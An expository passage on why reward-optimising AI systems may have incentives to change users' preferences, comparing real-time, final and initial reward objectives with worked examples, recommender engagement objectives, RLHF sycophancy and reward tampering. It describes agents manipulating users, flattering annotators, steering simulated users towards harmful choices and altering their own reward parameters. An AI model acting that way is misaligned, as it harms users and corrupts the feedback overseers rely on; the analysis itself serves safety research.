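Farquhar and colleagues warn that leaving something out of the reward function is not enough to remove the incentive to influence it if it affects other things that the reward does include. In a recommender described by Carey, the agent maximises a count of clicks, but its choice of posts affects the user's opinions, which in turn affect clicks. It may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on, so posts that provoke strong emotions may earn the agent more clicks later. Suppose a calm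 user clicks on three posts a day and an angry user clicks on six. The agent then has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the user's mood, because it would gain three clicks tomorrow if it could show today's ordinary posts while leaving the user as angry as inflammatory posts would have.

A click can be modeled on either of these routes. Carroll and colleagues treat it as the user's evaluation of a post, which puts it on the scoring route, while Carey treats it as something the user does. The choice matters when a designer tries to hold the reward function constant. If only the number of points per click is held constant, the agent can still influence the user's tendency to click. Holding the user's evaluations constant, so that the agent is rewarded for what the original user would have thought of each post, does more to reduce the incentive to influence the user.

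The later-action route is easier to overlook. In Farquhar and colleagues' diagram of sequential decisions, the agent observes the person's current state before each action, so its later actions can depend on how it affects the person now. Suppose an agent acts twice, and natural Bob's reward function scores both steps. At the second step, the agent will give Bob what he wants at that point, which is nothing if he is natural and conspiracy theories if he is influenced. The best first action is to do nothing. Bob then stays natural, the agent does nothing again, and the total reward is 10 + 10 = 20.

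If the agent takes the same first action but Bob is in the state he would have been in after "influence", the first step still earns 10. At the second step, the agent shows influenced Bob the conspiracy theories he wants, and natural Bob's reward function gives this −100. The total is −90 instead of 20, so the agent has an ICI on Bob's state. The total changes only because the agent acts differently at the second step. The reward function stays the same, and Bob does nothing that affects the reward. If the agent did nothing at the second step regardless of Bob's state, the total would be 20 either way and there would be no ICI.

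This could matter for systems that developers retrain on fresh feedback. The current version of an assistant might have an incentive to influence the user because the user's feedback will help train the next version. This incentive can exist only if the current version's objective covers the period after retraining.

In the general diagram of Farquhar and colleagues, all three routes are open because the reward can depend on the person's state, the person's state affects the rest of the world, and the agent observes that state. A designer who wants to remove the ICI on θ can close each route separately. Alternatively, the designer can use a path-specific objective, which removes the effect of the action on θ from the agent's calculation.

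### Influence without a direct incentive

An indirect influence incentive exists when every optimal policy changes the person, but only as a side effect that earns the agent no reward. The randomly acting agent from Carroll and colleagues is an example. It is almost certain to change Bob over ten steps, but it would earn the same reward if someone set his state separately, so it has no ICI. This is true even if the agent can observe Bob. The best policy is equally random whatever state he is in, so his state doesn't affect reward through the agent's later actions.

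The example doesn't strictly fit Carroll and colleagues' framework. Their objectives U(ξ) score individual trajectories, and a single trajectory doesn't show whether the policy that produced it was random. For any such objective, some deterministic policy does at least as well as every random one, so no U(ξ) can make random behaviour the only optimal choice.

We can fix the example by showing the agent a coin toss before each step and giving it one point for taking the "influence" action after heads or doing nothing after tails. The only optimal policy is to follow the coin. Bob's chances are the same as before, the objective now scores trajectories, and his state still has no effect on the reward.

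Carey also gives a graphical test for side effects. His definition of an impact incentive compares optimal policies with a baseline policy, as the broad definition does, but adds a distance function and a threshold for how much change counts. A graph admits an impact incentive on a variable if and only if both that variable and a utility node are downstream of the decision, possibly on separate paths. The graph in the coin example admits an impact incentive on Bob because one arrow runs from the action to Bob and another from the action to the points.

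Almost any system that interacts with people meets this condition, since its actions affect both its reward and the person it talks to. A designer may therefore be able to use the graph to rule out a direct influence incentive, but can almost never use it to rule out an indirect one.

Impact incentives also detect some changes that the broad definition misses. Suppose half of users would become extremists without a feed and half would stay moderate, and the feed reverses every user's outcome. Half are still extremists, so if θ records only that share, the probabilities match and there is no influence under the broad definition. Carey compares each user with the same user under the baseline, and by that measure the feed has changed everybody. But nobody can observe the same user in both situations. An experiment can compare groups, which is enough for the broad definition but not for this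 one.

### A direct incentive without influence

An agent can also have an ICI without changing anyone. One example is the recommender that chooses between news and clickbait, where clickbait earns more reward immediately but leaves the user disillusioned. Over a long horizon with real-time reward, Carroll and colleagues find that the best policy shows a trusting user news at every step except the last, when it shows clickbait. Their inaction policy also shows news, so until the last step the two policies are the same and the user develops just as they would have anyway.

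The agent still has an ICI on the user's trust at each of those steps. If it showed news but the user's trust were what it would have been after clickbait, the user would be disillusioned when judging the next recommendation, and the agent would earn less reward. In this case, the agent preserves trust as a means to reward.

At the last step, the agent influences the user without a direct incentive. It shows clickbait and the user becomes disillusioned, but no later step remains in which this could reduce the agent's reward. Real-time reward evaluates the last step using the user's state before the clickbait changes it, so there is no path from the final state to utility, and the disillusionment is a side effect. For most of the episode, the same optimal policy has a direct incentive but does not influence the user.

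The ICI is therefore not a stricter version of the influence incentive, and the absence of an ICI does not guarantee safety. The table shows how the two definitions apply.

| Case | Does the best policy change the person? | Is there an ICI on the person's state? |
|---|---|---|
| Bob judges one step as he is at the end | Yes | Yes |
| The agent follows a coin toss | Yes | No |
| Clickbait recommender, before the last step | No | Yes |
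| Natural Bob judges one step | No | No |

Measures that protect people can also create instrumental control incentives (ICIs). Carey notes that if a designer penalises an agent for moving a user's opinions away from a baseline, the agent has an ICI on those opinions, because keeping them near the baseline improves its score. Whether an ICI is harmful depends on what kind of influence over the variable improves the agent's score.

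### Whether side effects count as incentives

Some people would not call the coin-following agent's effect on Bob an incentive, because in everyday speech an incentive is a reason to do something, and the agent has no reason to change him. Research based on causal diagrams has mostly followed this usage and treated such changes as accidents. Carroll and colleagues count them as incentives because an agent successfully trained to maximise the objective will change the person whether or not the change itself earns reward.

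The disagreement is partly about what a word means, but it affects what designers try to achieve. Removing the ICI solves most of the problem if side effects are usually harmless, but may solve very little if they are often harmful.

Farquhar and colleagues make this assumption explicit. They call part of the world delicate if it is both subtle, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action can easily lead to bad outcomes. A person's political beliefs might qualify. There may be no ethical ranking of the possible beliefs, or it may be wrong for a company to write one down. In other cases a ranking exists, but designers don't trust themselves to describe it, the agent could disable whatever enforces it, or the law forbids acting on it, as it may with the market price of an asset. Designers may also leave a variable out of the reward to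 keep roles separate, as when a judge may have to apply the law without regard to the political consequences.

For a delicate state, removing the ICI leads to safe outcomes only if the state is also stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily for someone who presses the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They also compare it to a software repository that the owner can delete only by typing a confirmation phrase, which prevents accidental deletion but not deliberate deletion. Removing the ICI is meant for people whose minds are similarly open to deliberate manipulation but not easily changed by accident.

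Bob is not stable, because a single "influence" action converts him. If he converted only after ten such actions in a row, the coin-following agent would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of converting him over ten steps, while an agent that gained enough from his conversion would convert him every time. Bob would then be manipulable but fairly stable, at least when the agent acts at random.

Side effects can also be systematic. Suppose the designer pays the agent one point for every conspiracy video it shows, whatever Bob thinks of it. The agent will show ten in a row and convert him with certainty. Bob's state has no effect on the reward, so there is still no ICI. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that when a delicate variable is statistically related to the agent's utility, the agent may influence it systematically without an incentive to do so. The puzzle box is a poor model of such cases, because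 the agent's actions in them are not random. Carey gives a more ordinary example, in which the most persuasive videos are also the ones the user most wants to click on at the outset. A recommender could then change the user's preferences just by catering to their initial ones.

Nobody has a method for proving that a state is stable, but one can show that it isn't by finding ordinary behaviour that leads to a bad outcome. Farquhar and colleagues hypothesize that political beliefs may be relatively stable, since most people can think critically and are exposed to influences in many directions. Carroll and colleagues reply that many real domains do not appear to be stable, and cite a simulated recommender from Farquhar and colleagues' paper. One simulation is weak evidence about many real domains, but it is enough to show that designers can't assume stability.

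In the experiment on X described earlier, switching real users to the algorithmic feed changed their political views only slightly on average, but in a consistent direction, which one would not expect if the feed's influence were random. The experiment can't establish whether the shift helped the ranking algorithm meet its objective, so it doesn't settle whether political views are stable in the sense relevant here. Whether the shift was bad is a separate question.

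Carroll and colleagues' broader use of "incentive" seems safer for a designer who is responsible for what a system does to people. The narrower concept is more useful for deciding how to fix the system, because a designer can remove a direct incentive by changing what the reward depends on.

### Intention and the agent's own model

An ICI is close to the ordinary idea of changing someone on purpose, but not quite the same. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention for agents in causal models. It refines Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's earlier definition of intending to influence a variable by defining the intention to cause a particular outcome. In Bob's case, the first would be intending to affect his state of mind, and the second would be intending that he become a conspiracy theorist.

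Ward and colleagues find two faults in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of an intended outcome. It allows an agent to intend an outcome that it cannot influence, and it can fail to count an outcome as intended when that outcome was intuitively the reason for the agent's choice.

Carey restates the test as a comparison between the policy the agent chose, π*, and a worse policy, π′. The agent follows π′, but the variable takes the value it would have had under π*. If π′ then does at least as well as π*, the effect on that variable explains why the agent preferred π*, and the agent intended to influence it. If only a group of variables together has this result, the test uses the smallest such group. Carey calls this additive intent. He also proposes a reverse version, subtractive intent, in which the agent follows π* but the variable takes its value under π′. Intent is present if π* then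 does no better than π′.

The two tests give different results for Bob. In the one-step case, with Bob scoring as he is at the end, "influence" earns 100 and inaction earns 10. In the additive test, the agent does nothing but Bob becomes influenced anyway. Influenced Bob gives inaction −100, which is less than 100, so the agent did not intend to influence him. In the subtractive test, the agent takes the "influence" action but Bob stays natural. He gives it −100, which is less than 10, so the agent did intend to influence him. The results differ because the same action both changes Bob and supplies the content that the changed Bob enjoys. The subtractive result seems closer to what most people would say about an agent that makes Bob a conspiracy theorist and then earns reward from his changed preferences.

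Subtractive intent also resembles the ICI more closely, because both start from the optimal policy and change one variable. The ICI requires only that the agent's utility change, while subtractive intent requires it to fall to the alternative policy's level or lower. Both kinds of intent have the same graphical test as the ICI, which is whether a path runs from the decision through the variable to utility.

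Carey assesses intention in a model of the agent's beliefs, because intention depends on what the agent believes, but he assesses an ICI in a model of reality. The two models can differ. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot entirely on simulated users whose cognitive states never change. The training model has no path from the chatbot's actions to θ, so the chatbot can't intend to influence anyone. Real users' cognitive states do change, and a model of the deployed system may well have such a path.

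Carroll and colleagues credit Ward and colleagues with this distinction between the agent's point of view and the environment's. Carroll and colleagues define incentives from the environment's point of view, so an incentive exists if the best policies change real people, whatever the agent represented during training. They say that earlier work on incentives mostly used the causal structure of the training setup instead. Farquhar and colleagues do this explicitly. They look for ICIs in the modified graph that they train the agent to optimise, where its actions have no effect on the delicate state. Carey, by contrast, describes an ICI as a fact about reality. An assurance that a system has no ICI on its users is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the causal model used in the test.

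Whether an effect is an ICI or a side effect can also depend on what is treated as the agent, even when the program, its behaviour and its consequences are the same. Carey describes a system that uses Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the whole system is the agent and reward is its utility, the state that follows its action lies on a path to utility and can have an ICI. If the agent is only the component that picks the highest estimate, its utility is the estimate itself, which exists before the next state does, so the effect on that state is a side effect.

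Everitt, Fox and colleagues report a similar problem with actor-critic systems, in which one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, so by the single-decision definition the actor has no ICI on the state of the world. It still behaves as if it were trying to control that state, because the critic has learned to predict the rewards that follow.

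These examples weaken the case for treating side effects as harmless. The Q-learner's effect on the next state is a side effect under one description, but training has still adjusted it to increase reward, and Carey points out that any harm it does may be finely tuned for that purpose. If the next state includes Bob, his conversion would count as an accident in a diagram that covers only the action-picking component, even though the system learned to convert him because doing so increased reward.

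## Rewards judged by the person as they become

Someone has to score the agent's actions, and the obvious candidate is the person who lives through them. Two of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare take this approach. Under real-time reward, the person scores each step as they are at that step:

U_RT(ξ) = Σ R_{θₜ}(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over t = 0, …, H − 1.

Under final reward, the person as they are at the end scores every step, including the ones that came before they changed:

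U_FR(ξ) = Σ R_{θ_H}(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over the same steps.

The argument for real-time reward is that whoever experiences a moment should judge it. The argument for final reward is that people's judgement tends to improve with hindsight. In both cases, the agent's actions affect which version of the person does the scoring. If a changed person would score more generously, the agent can get more reward by changing them, which is a direct influence incentive.

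### When converting Bob pays

As shown earlier, real-time reward makes it optimal to influence Bob at every step when there are ten steps. Over H steps, always influencing him earns −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100H − 200, and doing nothing earns 10H. Always influencing him therefore earns more when 90H exceeds 200, so from H = 3 onwards.

| Horizon | Always "do nothing", either objective | Always "influence", real-time reward | Always "influence", final reward |
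|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 1,000 |

No mixture of the two actions outperforms the better of these two policies. Carroll and colleagues give the correct threshold in their main text, but a table in their appendix lists this influence as optimal at every horizon. The arithmetic shows that it is not optimal for H = 1 or H = 2.

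Under final reward, influencing Bob yields the higher total even at H = 1. That total is always 200 higher than under real-time reward, because influenced Bob gives the first step 100 where natural Bob would have given it −100. Natural Bob's objection no longer lowers the agent's reward. Carroll and colleagues therefore expect final reward to permit even more influence over people than real-time reward does.

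In some cases, however, final reward works better than real-time reward. For the recommender that chooses between news and clickbait, real-time reward makes clickbait optimal at the last step. Under final reward, the best policy shows news throughout, because clickbait would leave the user disillusioned, and that disillusioned user would score the whole episode. Final reward thus discourages the agent from leaving people resentful, but it also encourages the agent to leave them easily pleased.

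### A general result for long horizons

Bob's numbers are invented, but Carroll and colleagues prove that real-time reward creates the same incentive in a fairly broad class of problems, which they call 2-reward DR-MDPs. In these problems, the person has two possible cognitive states, here called θ_before and θ_after, and starts in θ_before. They move to θ_after only if the agent takes an influence action in a particular world state. Nothing is random, the number of world states is finite, and the change is permanent.

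The theorem compares long-run averages. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns from the starting point (s, θ) as the number of steps goes to infinity. Let s′ be the world state just after the influence action. The condition is that, for some policy π and some ε > 0,

r̄(π, s′, θ_after) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ_before) > ε,

where the maximum covers every policy π₀ that never changes the person. If this holds, real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon.

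The theorem does not apply to Bob as described, because he goes back to normal when the agent stops influencing him. It would apply if his conversion were permanent. The totals in the table would then be the same, and the two averages would be 100 and 10.

The proof constructs a policy that takes the quickest route to where influence is possible, takes the influence action, and then behaves like π. The early steps may lose reward, but the loss is fixed, so it does not affect the average over an infinite number of steps. The policy's long-run average reward is therefore more than ε above that of any policy that does not influence the person. For each such policy, there is some horizon beyond which the influencing policy has the higher total reward.

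The last step is to find one horizon that works against all the rivals at once. Carroll and colleagues take the largest of the individual horizons, and argue that it exists because a finite DR-MDP has finitely many policies. That is true of deterministic policies that ignore the time, but Carroll and colleagues also let policies depend on the number of steps left. The number of such policies grows without limit as the horizon grows, so a largest individual horizon might not exist.

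The gap is easy to repair. Let g be the best long-run average available without influence, M the largest reward for a single step in θ_before, and n the number of world states. An agent that leaves the person alone just moves among these n states, and each time it comes back to one it has completed a loop. No loop can average more than g per step, because the agent could repeat it forever and beat the best average. If we cut all the loops out of a path of h steps, at most n − 1 steps remain, each worth at most M. The total is therefore at most

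gh + C, where C = (n − 1)(M − g).

This bound is the same for every rival, no matter how its actions depend on time. The influencing policy earns at least (g + ε)h − C′, for some constant C′, so it beats all the rivals once h exceeds (C + C′)/ε. In the permanent version of Bob's case, there is one world state and C is zero.

The theorem also requires that the inaction policy leave the person in θ_before, which the definition implies but does not state. Determinism and permanence simplify the proof, but the idea probably doesn't depend on them. For example, Bob recovers whenever the agent stops influencing him, and the agent still gains by influencing him at every step.

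The length of a "sufficiently long" horizon matters more. If an agent loses 200 points by changing someone and then gains 0.01 points a step, influence doesn't raise its total reward until after 20,000 steps. The theorem gives no reason to expect the incentive at any particular horizon a company might use.

Still, the condition requires only that some lasting change would make the person easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues describe a more lifelike case based on Overcooked, a video game in which a person and a robot make soup together. Each soup needs three onions and one plate. The person gets θ points of enjoyment for each onion they deliver and 1 − θ for each plate, and they come to prefer whichever job they do. Delivering an onion moves θ halfway to 1, and delivering a plate halves it. Each soup can give three points of enjoyment to someone who cares only about onions, but only one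 to someone who cares only about plates. The robot can therefore gain by standing in front of the plates until the person gives up and carries onions, as long as this doesn't delay too many soups, since each finished soup is worth 25 points.

### Incentives that come and go

The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Even if influence doesn't pay in the long run, it may pay for a while.

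In another example from Carroll and colleagues, the agent chooses at the first step whether to influence the person and must repeat that choice until the end. Doing nothing earns 1 point a step. Influence takes two steps to work, and the unchanged person scores each of them −10. The changed person scores the following steps 9, 8, 7 and so on. A game that is dull to learn, absorbing for a few weeks and then increasingly tiresome might follow this pattern.

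| Horizon | Total for doing nothing | Total for influencing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

At H = 1 the agent cannot change the person at all. From H = 2 it can, but doing so doesn't pay. There is an influence incentive from H = 6 to H = 15, and it disappears for good at H = 16. (The paper's summary table prints a score that is one point lower at each step after the change. The figures here follow its worked calculation, which is the version that gives these thresholds.)

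The incentive can even switch on and off forever as the horizon grows. Suppose influencing someone earns 1 point at every step, while leaving them alone earns 0.5 at the first step and then alternates between 2 and 0. Influencing them earns half a point more in total when the horizon is odd and half a point less when it is even. The theorem doesn't apply because both options average 1 point a step in the long run.

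Real products are unlikely to alternate like this, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. The example with a temporary gain seems more realistic. It means that a designer who checks for influence at one horizon can't assume the result holds at a longer or shorter one.

### When both selves want to be left alone

In the conspiracy example, Bob's two selves disagree, so no objective can satisfy both. Optimizing real-time reward can lead to bad results even when the selves agree.

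Carroll and colleagues show this with an example of a person who has two cognitive states, original and changed, with the same transitions as Bob's. The original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the changed self scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction at every step, so "always do nothing" is the best policy by either self's standards, and the case is not normatively ambiguous.

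Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50 in real-time reward. The optimal policy is to influence the person at every step except the last. It earns 0 at the first step, 20 at each of the next eight, and 25 at the last, for a total of 185. Because the changed self gives higher scores to everything, the agent keeps doing something that both selves dislike.

Final reward also goes wrong here. The best policy is to do nothing for nine steps, as both selves would like, and then influence the person at the tenth. The agent does this because the changed self scores the whole episode, and scores it higher than the original self would. It gives each of the first nine steps 25 and the last step 20, for a total of 245.

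| Policy over ten steps | Scored throughout by the original self | Scored throughout by the changed self |
|---|---|---|
| Always do nothing | 50 | 250 |
| Best policy under real-time reward | 5 | 205 |
| Best policy under final reward | 45 | 245 |

### Can scores from different selves be added?

A defender of real-time reward could accept this arithmetic but reject the conclusion. They could argue that real-time reward measures experienced welfare, or how good each moment is for the person living through it, and that an agent should therefore increase it. On this view, the changed person's life really is better, at 20 points a step instead of 5. Likewise, if influenced Bob really gets 100 points from each conspiracy video, then perhaps he should see them, and our discomfort shows only that we don't believe the numbers.

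Carroll and colleagues reply that the defence needs two assumptions. The first is that welfare over a period is the sum of the welfare at each moment. Philosophers dispute this, but Carroll and colleagues mostly accept it, since all their objectives use sums. The second is that a point given by one self is worth the same as a point given by another, and they try to stay neutral on this.

The incentive in both examples depends on the second assumption. If we divide all of influenced Bob's scores by 20, he still prefers influence to inaction, by 5 to −5, and the two Bobs disagree as much as before. But always influencing him now earns −100 + 5(H − 1), which is less than 10H at every horizon H, so the incentive disappears. In the unanimous case, subtracting 20 from both of the changed self's scores removes the incentive. The scores become 5 for inaction and 0 for influence, the same as the original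 self's, so the agent gains nothing by changing anyone.

This problem is practical as well as philosophical, because many reward-learning methods infer scores from people's choices between options. Under the usual Boltzmann model, the choice probabilities depend only on the difference between two scores, so a changed self with scores of 25 and 20 would make the same choices as one with scores of 5 and 0. The influence incentive depends on which pair is right, but comparisons made within that cognitive state can't show this.

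The defender might answer that the scores should reflect how much Bob minds. If he dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would score the first "influence" action far below −100. With a horizon of ten, −900 would be enough, because always influencing him would then earn 0 and doing nothing would earn 100. But natural Bob then has to choose his score based on the horizon and the scores influenced Bob will give, which Carroll and colleagues compare to strategic voting. If influenced Bob may do the same, he can raise his own score from 100 to 200. Always influencing him then earns 900, which is again more than doing nothing earns, so natural Bob has to respond, and the scores never settle.

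The disagreement seems to depend on what a score means. If it records how a moment feels, the defence has some merit, because the person's preference for inaction doesn't settle whether changing them would make their life go better. If it records what the person wants the agent to do, all things considered, then maximising real-time reward overrides a unanimous request. Carroll and colleagues prefer to respect the request. Their formalism doesn't quite settle the matter, because its reward functions score actions and world states but not the change from one self to another. A person who disliked the agent's nudges but was glad to become someone happier would have no direct way to express that.

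The defence is weaker for the systems companies actually train. A click or thumbs-up is at best a rough sign of how a moment felt to the user, and nobody has shown that a click from a changed user is worth as much as one from the same user before the change.

### Recommenders trained on engagement

The reward for a recommender trained by reinforcement learning is usually engagement, such as a click. Whether the user clicks depends on what they are like when the recommendation appears, so maximising total clicks amounts to maximising real-time reward.

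This match is only approximate. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system's record of each user is detailed enough to reveal their cognitive state, that people in the same state change in the same ways, and that the training data cover the situations the system will meet. Without these assumptions, the learned reward mixes the judgements of many people in many states of mind. They doubt that this mixture would happen to balance a person's selves correctly, so they expect it to create influence incentives too, though these would be harder to analyse.

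Many recommenders optimize only for immediate engagement. According to *Impatient Bandits* (2025), companies commonly train a model to predict the chance that a user will briefly engage with each item, then show the item with the highest chance. But some platforms have moved towards longer horizons, and their stated aims are close to the formalism.

At Pinterest, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, write the ideal objective for a user as

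E[Σ γᵗ Rₜ],

where Rₜ is 1 if the user comes back within a set time after step t and 0 otherwise, and γ is a discount factor. The expectation covers both the recommender's choices and the "user dynamics", meaning the way the user responds over time. If a recommendation turns an occasional visitor into a regular one, all the later visits count in its favour.

Return visits are too rare and too delayed to train on directly, so the deployed ranking models use earlier signals, such as whether the user later saves or downloads something in the same session. To choose these signals, Wang and colleagues studied people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. In about 4% of cases, use rose to at least three days in each of the next two weeks, and they looked for behaviour that preceded this rise. The rewards they selected therefore predict a lasting change in the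 user. The analysis is observational, and someone can visit a website more often without wanting anything different from it. But if the recommender can cause such changes, its objective rewards it for doing so.

*Impatient Bandits* describes how Spotify's engineers designed a long-term recommender around the hypothesis that recommendations satisfy users by helping them form recurring listening habits. Forming a habit changes the person, and the recommender is meant to earn its reward through that change. The change may well be welcome, as when somebody finds a podcast they look forward to every week, but real-time reward doesn't distinguish this habit from one the listener would rather not have.

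### Language models trained on human feedback

The usual way to train a chatbot on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

Which objective this resembles depends on what counts as a step and when the person gives the score:

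| Training set-up | One step | Who scores it | Closest objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users rate every reply, and the chatbot maximises the sum over a conversation | A reply | The user at that point in the conversation | Real-time reward |
| Users rate the whole conversation when it ends | A reply | The user at the end | Final reward |
| Annotators compare complete replies | A token (a word or part of a word) | The annotator after reading the reply | Final reward |

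The last row describes standard RLHF. Carroll and colleagues admit that this stretches the idea of changing preferences, because the annotator "changes" only while reading one reply. If the whole reply counts as one step, the same training looks myopic instead. The description is still apt because the annotator judges the reply after it has had its effect, so a reply that wins them over by flattery, false confidence or leaving out awkward facts gets the same credit as one that is better. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) cites an experiment in which RLHF raised evaluators' ratings without any real improvement in the answers.

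Some companies also train on feedback from their users. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user would respond to a message with a heart emoji, which users do for only about 0.1% of messages. They chose this signal partly because it correlated with retention. A rise of ten percentage points in a new user's share of heart reactions was associated with 8% higher odds that the user would still be active in the second week. They combined the predicted hearts with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that weighted hearts most heavily received 28% more of them than the baseline.

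In April 2025, OpenAI similarly updated GPT-4o using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping the model's tendency to flatter in check. It withdrew the update within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help if users come to resent flattery. But a person's long-term satisfaction also depends on who they become, so a chatbot that optimised it over many conversations would have more opportunity to increase its reward by changing them.

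### Can a frozen reward model pay for changing the user?

One might object that most of this doesn't apply to ordinary RLHF. The annotators are paid strangers, and developers freeze the reward model once the annotators have finished. A user who later becomes a conspiracy theorist doesn't change the reward model, so it is unclear how the chatbot could have earned any reward by changing that user.

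The objection is largely right for the simplest kind of training, in which each reply is scored separately and nothing later in the conversation counts. A lasting change in the user then does not increase the chatbot's reward. Carroll and colleagues agree that when the feedback comes from a third party, the direct incentive is to influence the annotator. Users may still be influenced as a side effect, because writing that persuades annotators will probably persuade other readers too.

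The objection fails, however, if training rewards whole conversations and the reward model can see what the user says in them. A frozen reward model always gives the same situation the same score, but the agent can still change the situation, which includes the user's state of mind.

Suppose the developers collect ratings of the agent's actions from both natural Bob and influenced Bob, each judging by the preferences he has at the time. They train a reward model that applies natural Bob's scores when the user sounds like natural Bob and influenced Bob's scores when he sounds like influenced Bob, then freeze it. The totals are the same as under real-time reward, so influencing Bob still earns the agent more total reward from H = 3 onwards. Freezing the model does not remove this incentive because the agent's actions still determine which set of scores applies.

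The same thing can happen with third-party annotators if they tend to score conversations higher when the user seems content. Suppose the frozen model gives 8 points to a reply in a cheerful conversation and 5 to an equally good reply in an anxious one. A chatbot that soothes the user at the start, truthfully or not, gains 3 points on every later reply. This is the behaviour route from the earlier discussion of causal diagrams. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports that chatbots trained on simulated users learned to steer those users towards harmful choices when the choices would improve later feedback.

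Not all developers freeze the reward. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, retrains its Composer model on real users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. ("Real-time" in the title refers to the speed of retraining, not to the objective.) If users become less demanding, the next round of training will reflect that. Whether any version has an incentive to make them less demanding depends on whether its own reward includes their later reactions. Jackson and colleagues expect that, as coding tasks get longer, users will judge complete outcomes more often than single edits, which would bring the feedback closer to final reward.

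A reward model would protect Bob if its scores didn't depend on whether he had been converted. If the annotators marked down conspiracy theories no matter who asked for them, and gave no extra credit for a contented user, the chatbot would gain no reward by converting him. But the chatbot would then be judged by a fixed standard that someone else chose, rather than by Bob's own standards before or after he changes.

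## Rewards judged by a fixed standard

A fixed standard need not come from strangers. The designer can take the person's own standards at the start and score every later step by them:

U_IR(ξ) = Σ R_{θ₀}(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over t = 0, …, H − 1.

Carroll and colleagues call this objective "initial reward". It is appealing because no action can alter θ₀, so the agent seems to have nothing to gain by altering the person. If Bob starts out natural, the best policy is to do nothing, and the incentive that real-time reward created disappears.

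Training takes roughly this form when a developer learns a reward model of a user on the first day and then trains the system on long simulated conversations. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot whose client starts out approving of his own unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot will encourage those habits, even if the client would soon have begun to question them. (The reward model must keep applying the first day's scores however the client later sounds.)

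Using a fixed standard removes the scoring route, in which a changed person gives different scores. The behaviour route remains, because a changed person may do things that the original person's reward function scores differently. The later-action route may also remain, depending on how the agent plans.

### Optimising the current reward function

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a close relative of initial reward. Their agent's reward function is a program with parameters Θₜ at time t, and the agent may be able to change them. An ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), so whichever version of the program is running at step t scores that step. This is the counterpart of real-time reward. Under current-reward-function optimisation, an idea they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, the agent at time k instead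 maximises

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ), summed over the later steps t = k + 1, …, m,

where m is the last step. The program running now scores the whole imagined future.

Unlike initial reward, this standard can change between steps. At the next step the agent plans with Θₖ₊₁, and if the parameters have changed, it may undo its earlier work. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency (TI) and distinguish two kinds of agent. A "TI-considering" agent takes into account that it will later follow a different reward function, while a "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if it would keep following the current one.

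A small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area illustrates the difference. The designers want diamonds, but the reward program at first rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also flip the program's parameters itself by standing on certain tiles.

| Agent | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Makes the program reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both |
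| TI-considering | Avoids the user and the parameter tiles, and collects rocks |
| TI-ignoring | Neither avoids the user nor touches the parameters, and collects diamonds |

The same contrast appears if we replace the program with Bob's reward function. Suppose there are two steps, Bob is natural, and a friend is about to send him a video that will convert him before the second step. The agent can hide the friend's message. Natural Bob gives hiding it a score of 0 and doing nothing a score of 10.

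The TI-considering agent foresees that it would show a converted Bob conspiracy theories at the second step, which natural Bob scores at −100. Hiding the message earns 0 + 10 = 10 and doing nothing earns 10 − 100 = −90, so it hides the message. This is an example of the later-action route. The TI-ignoring agent assumes that it will do nothing at the second step either way. It therefore expects 10 from hiding the message and 20 from doing nothing, so it lets the message through. Once Bob has converted, it shows him conspiracy theories, because his new reward function is the current one.

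Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between the two designs depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. That question seems manageable for a program with a known owner. But for Bob, it becomes the old question of which changes in him are legitimate, and neither agent distinguishes between propaganda and good advice from a friend.

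The choice of learning algorithm may determine whether an agent is TI-considering or TI-ignoring, even if no one chose the algorithm for that reason. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring, while some variants of SARSA, a related algorithm that learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may be naturally TI-considering.

### A user's mind is not private

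The guarantees for these agents rest on three assumptions about the reward parameters:

- They are private, meaning that they do not directly affect the state of the world.
- They are uninformative, meaning that they reveal nothing about how the world will develop.
- The reward function is state-based, meaning that it scores states of the world and not later values of the parameters.

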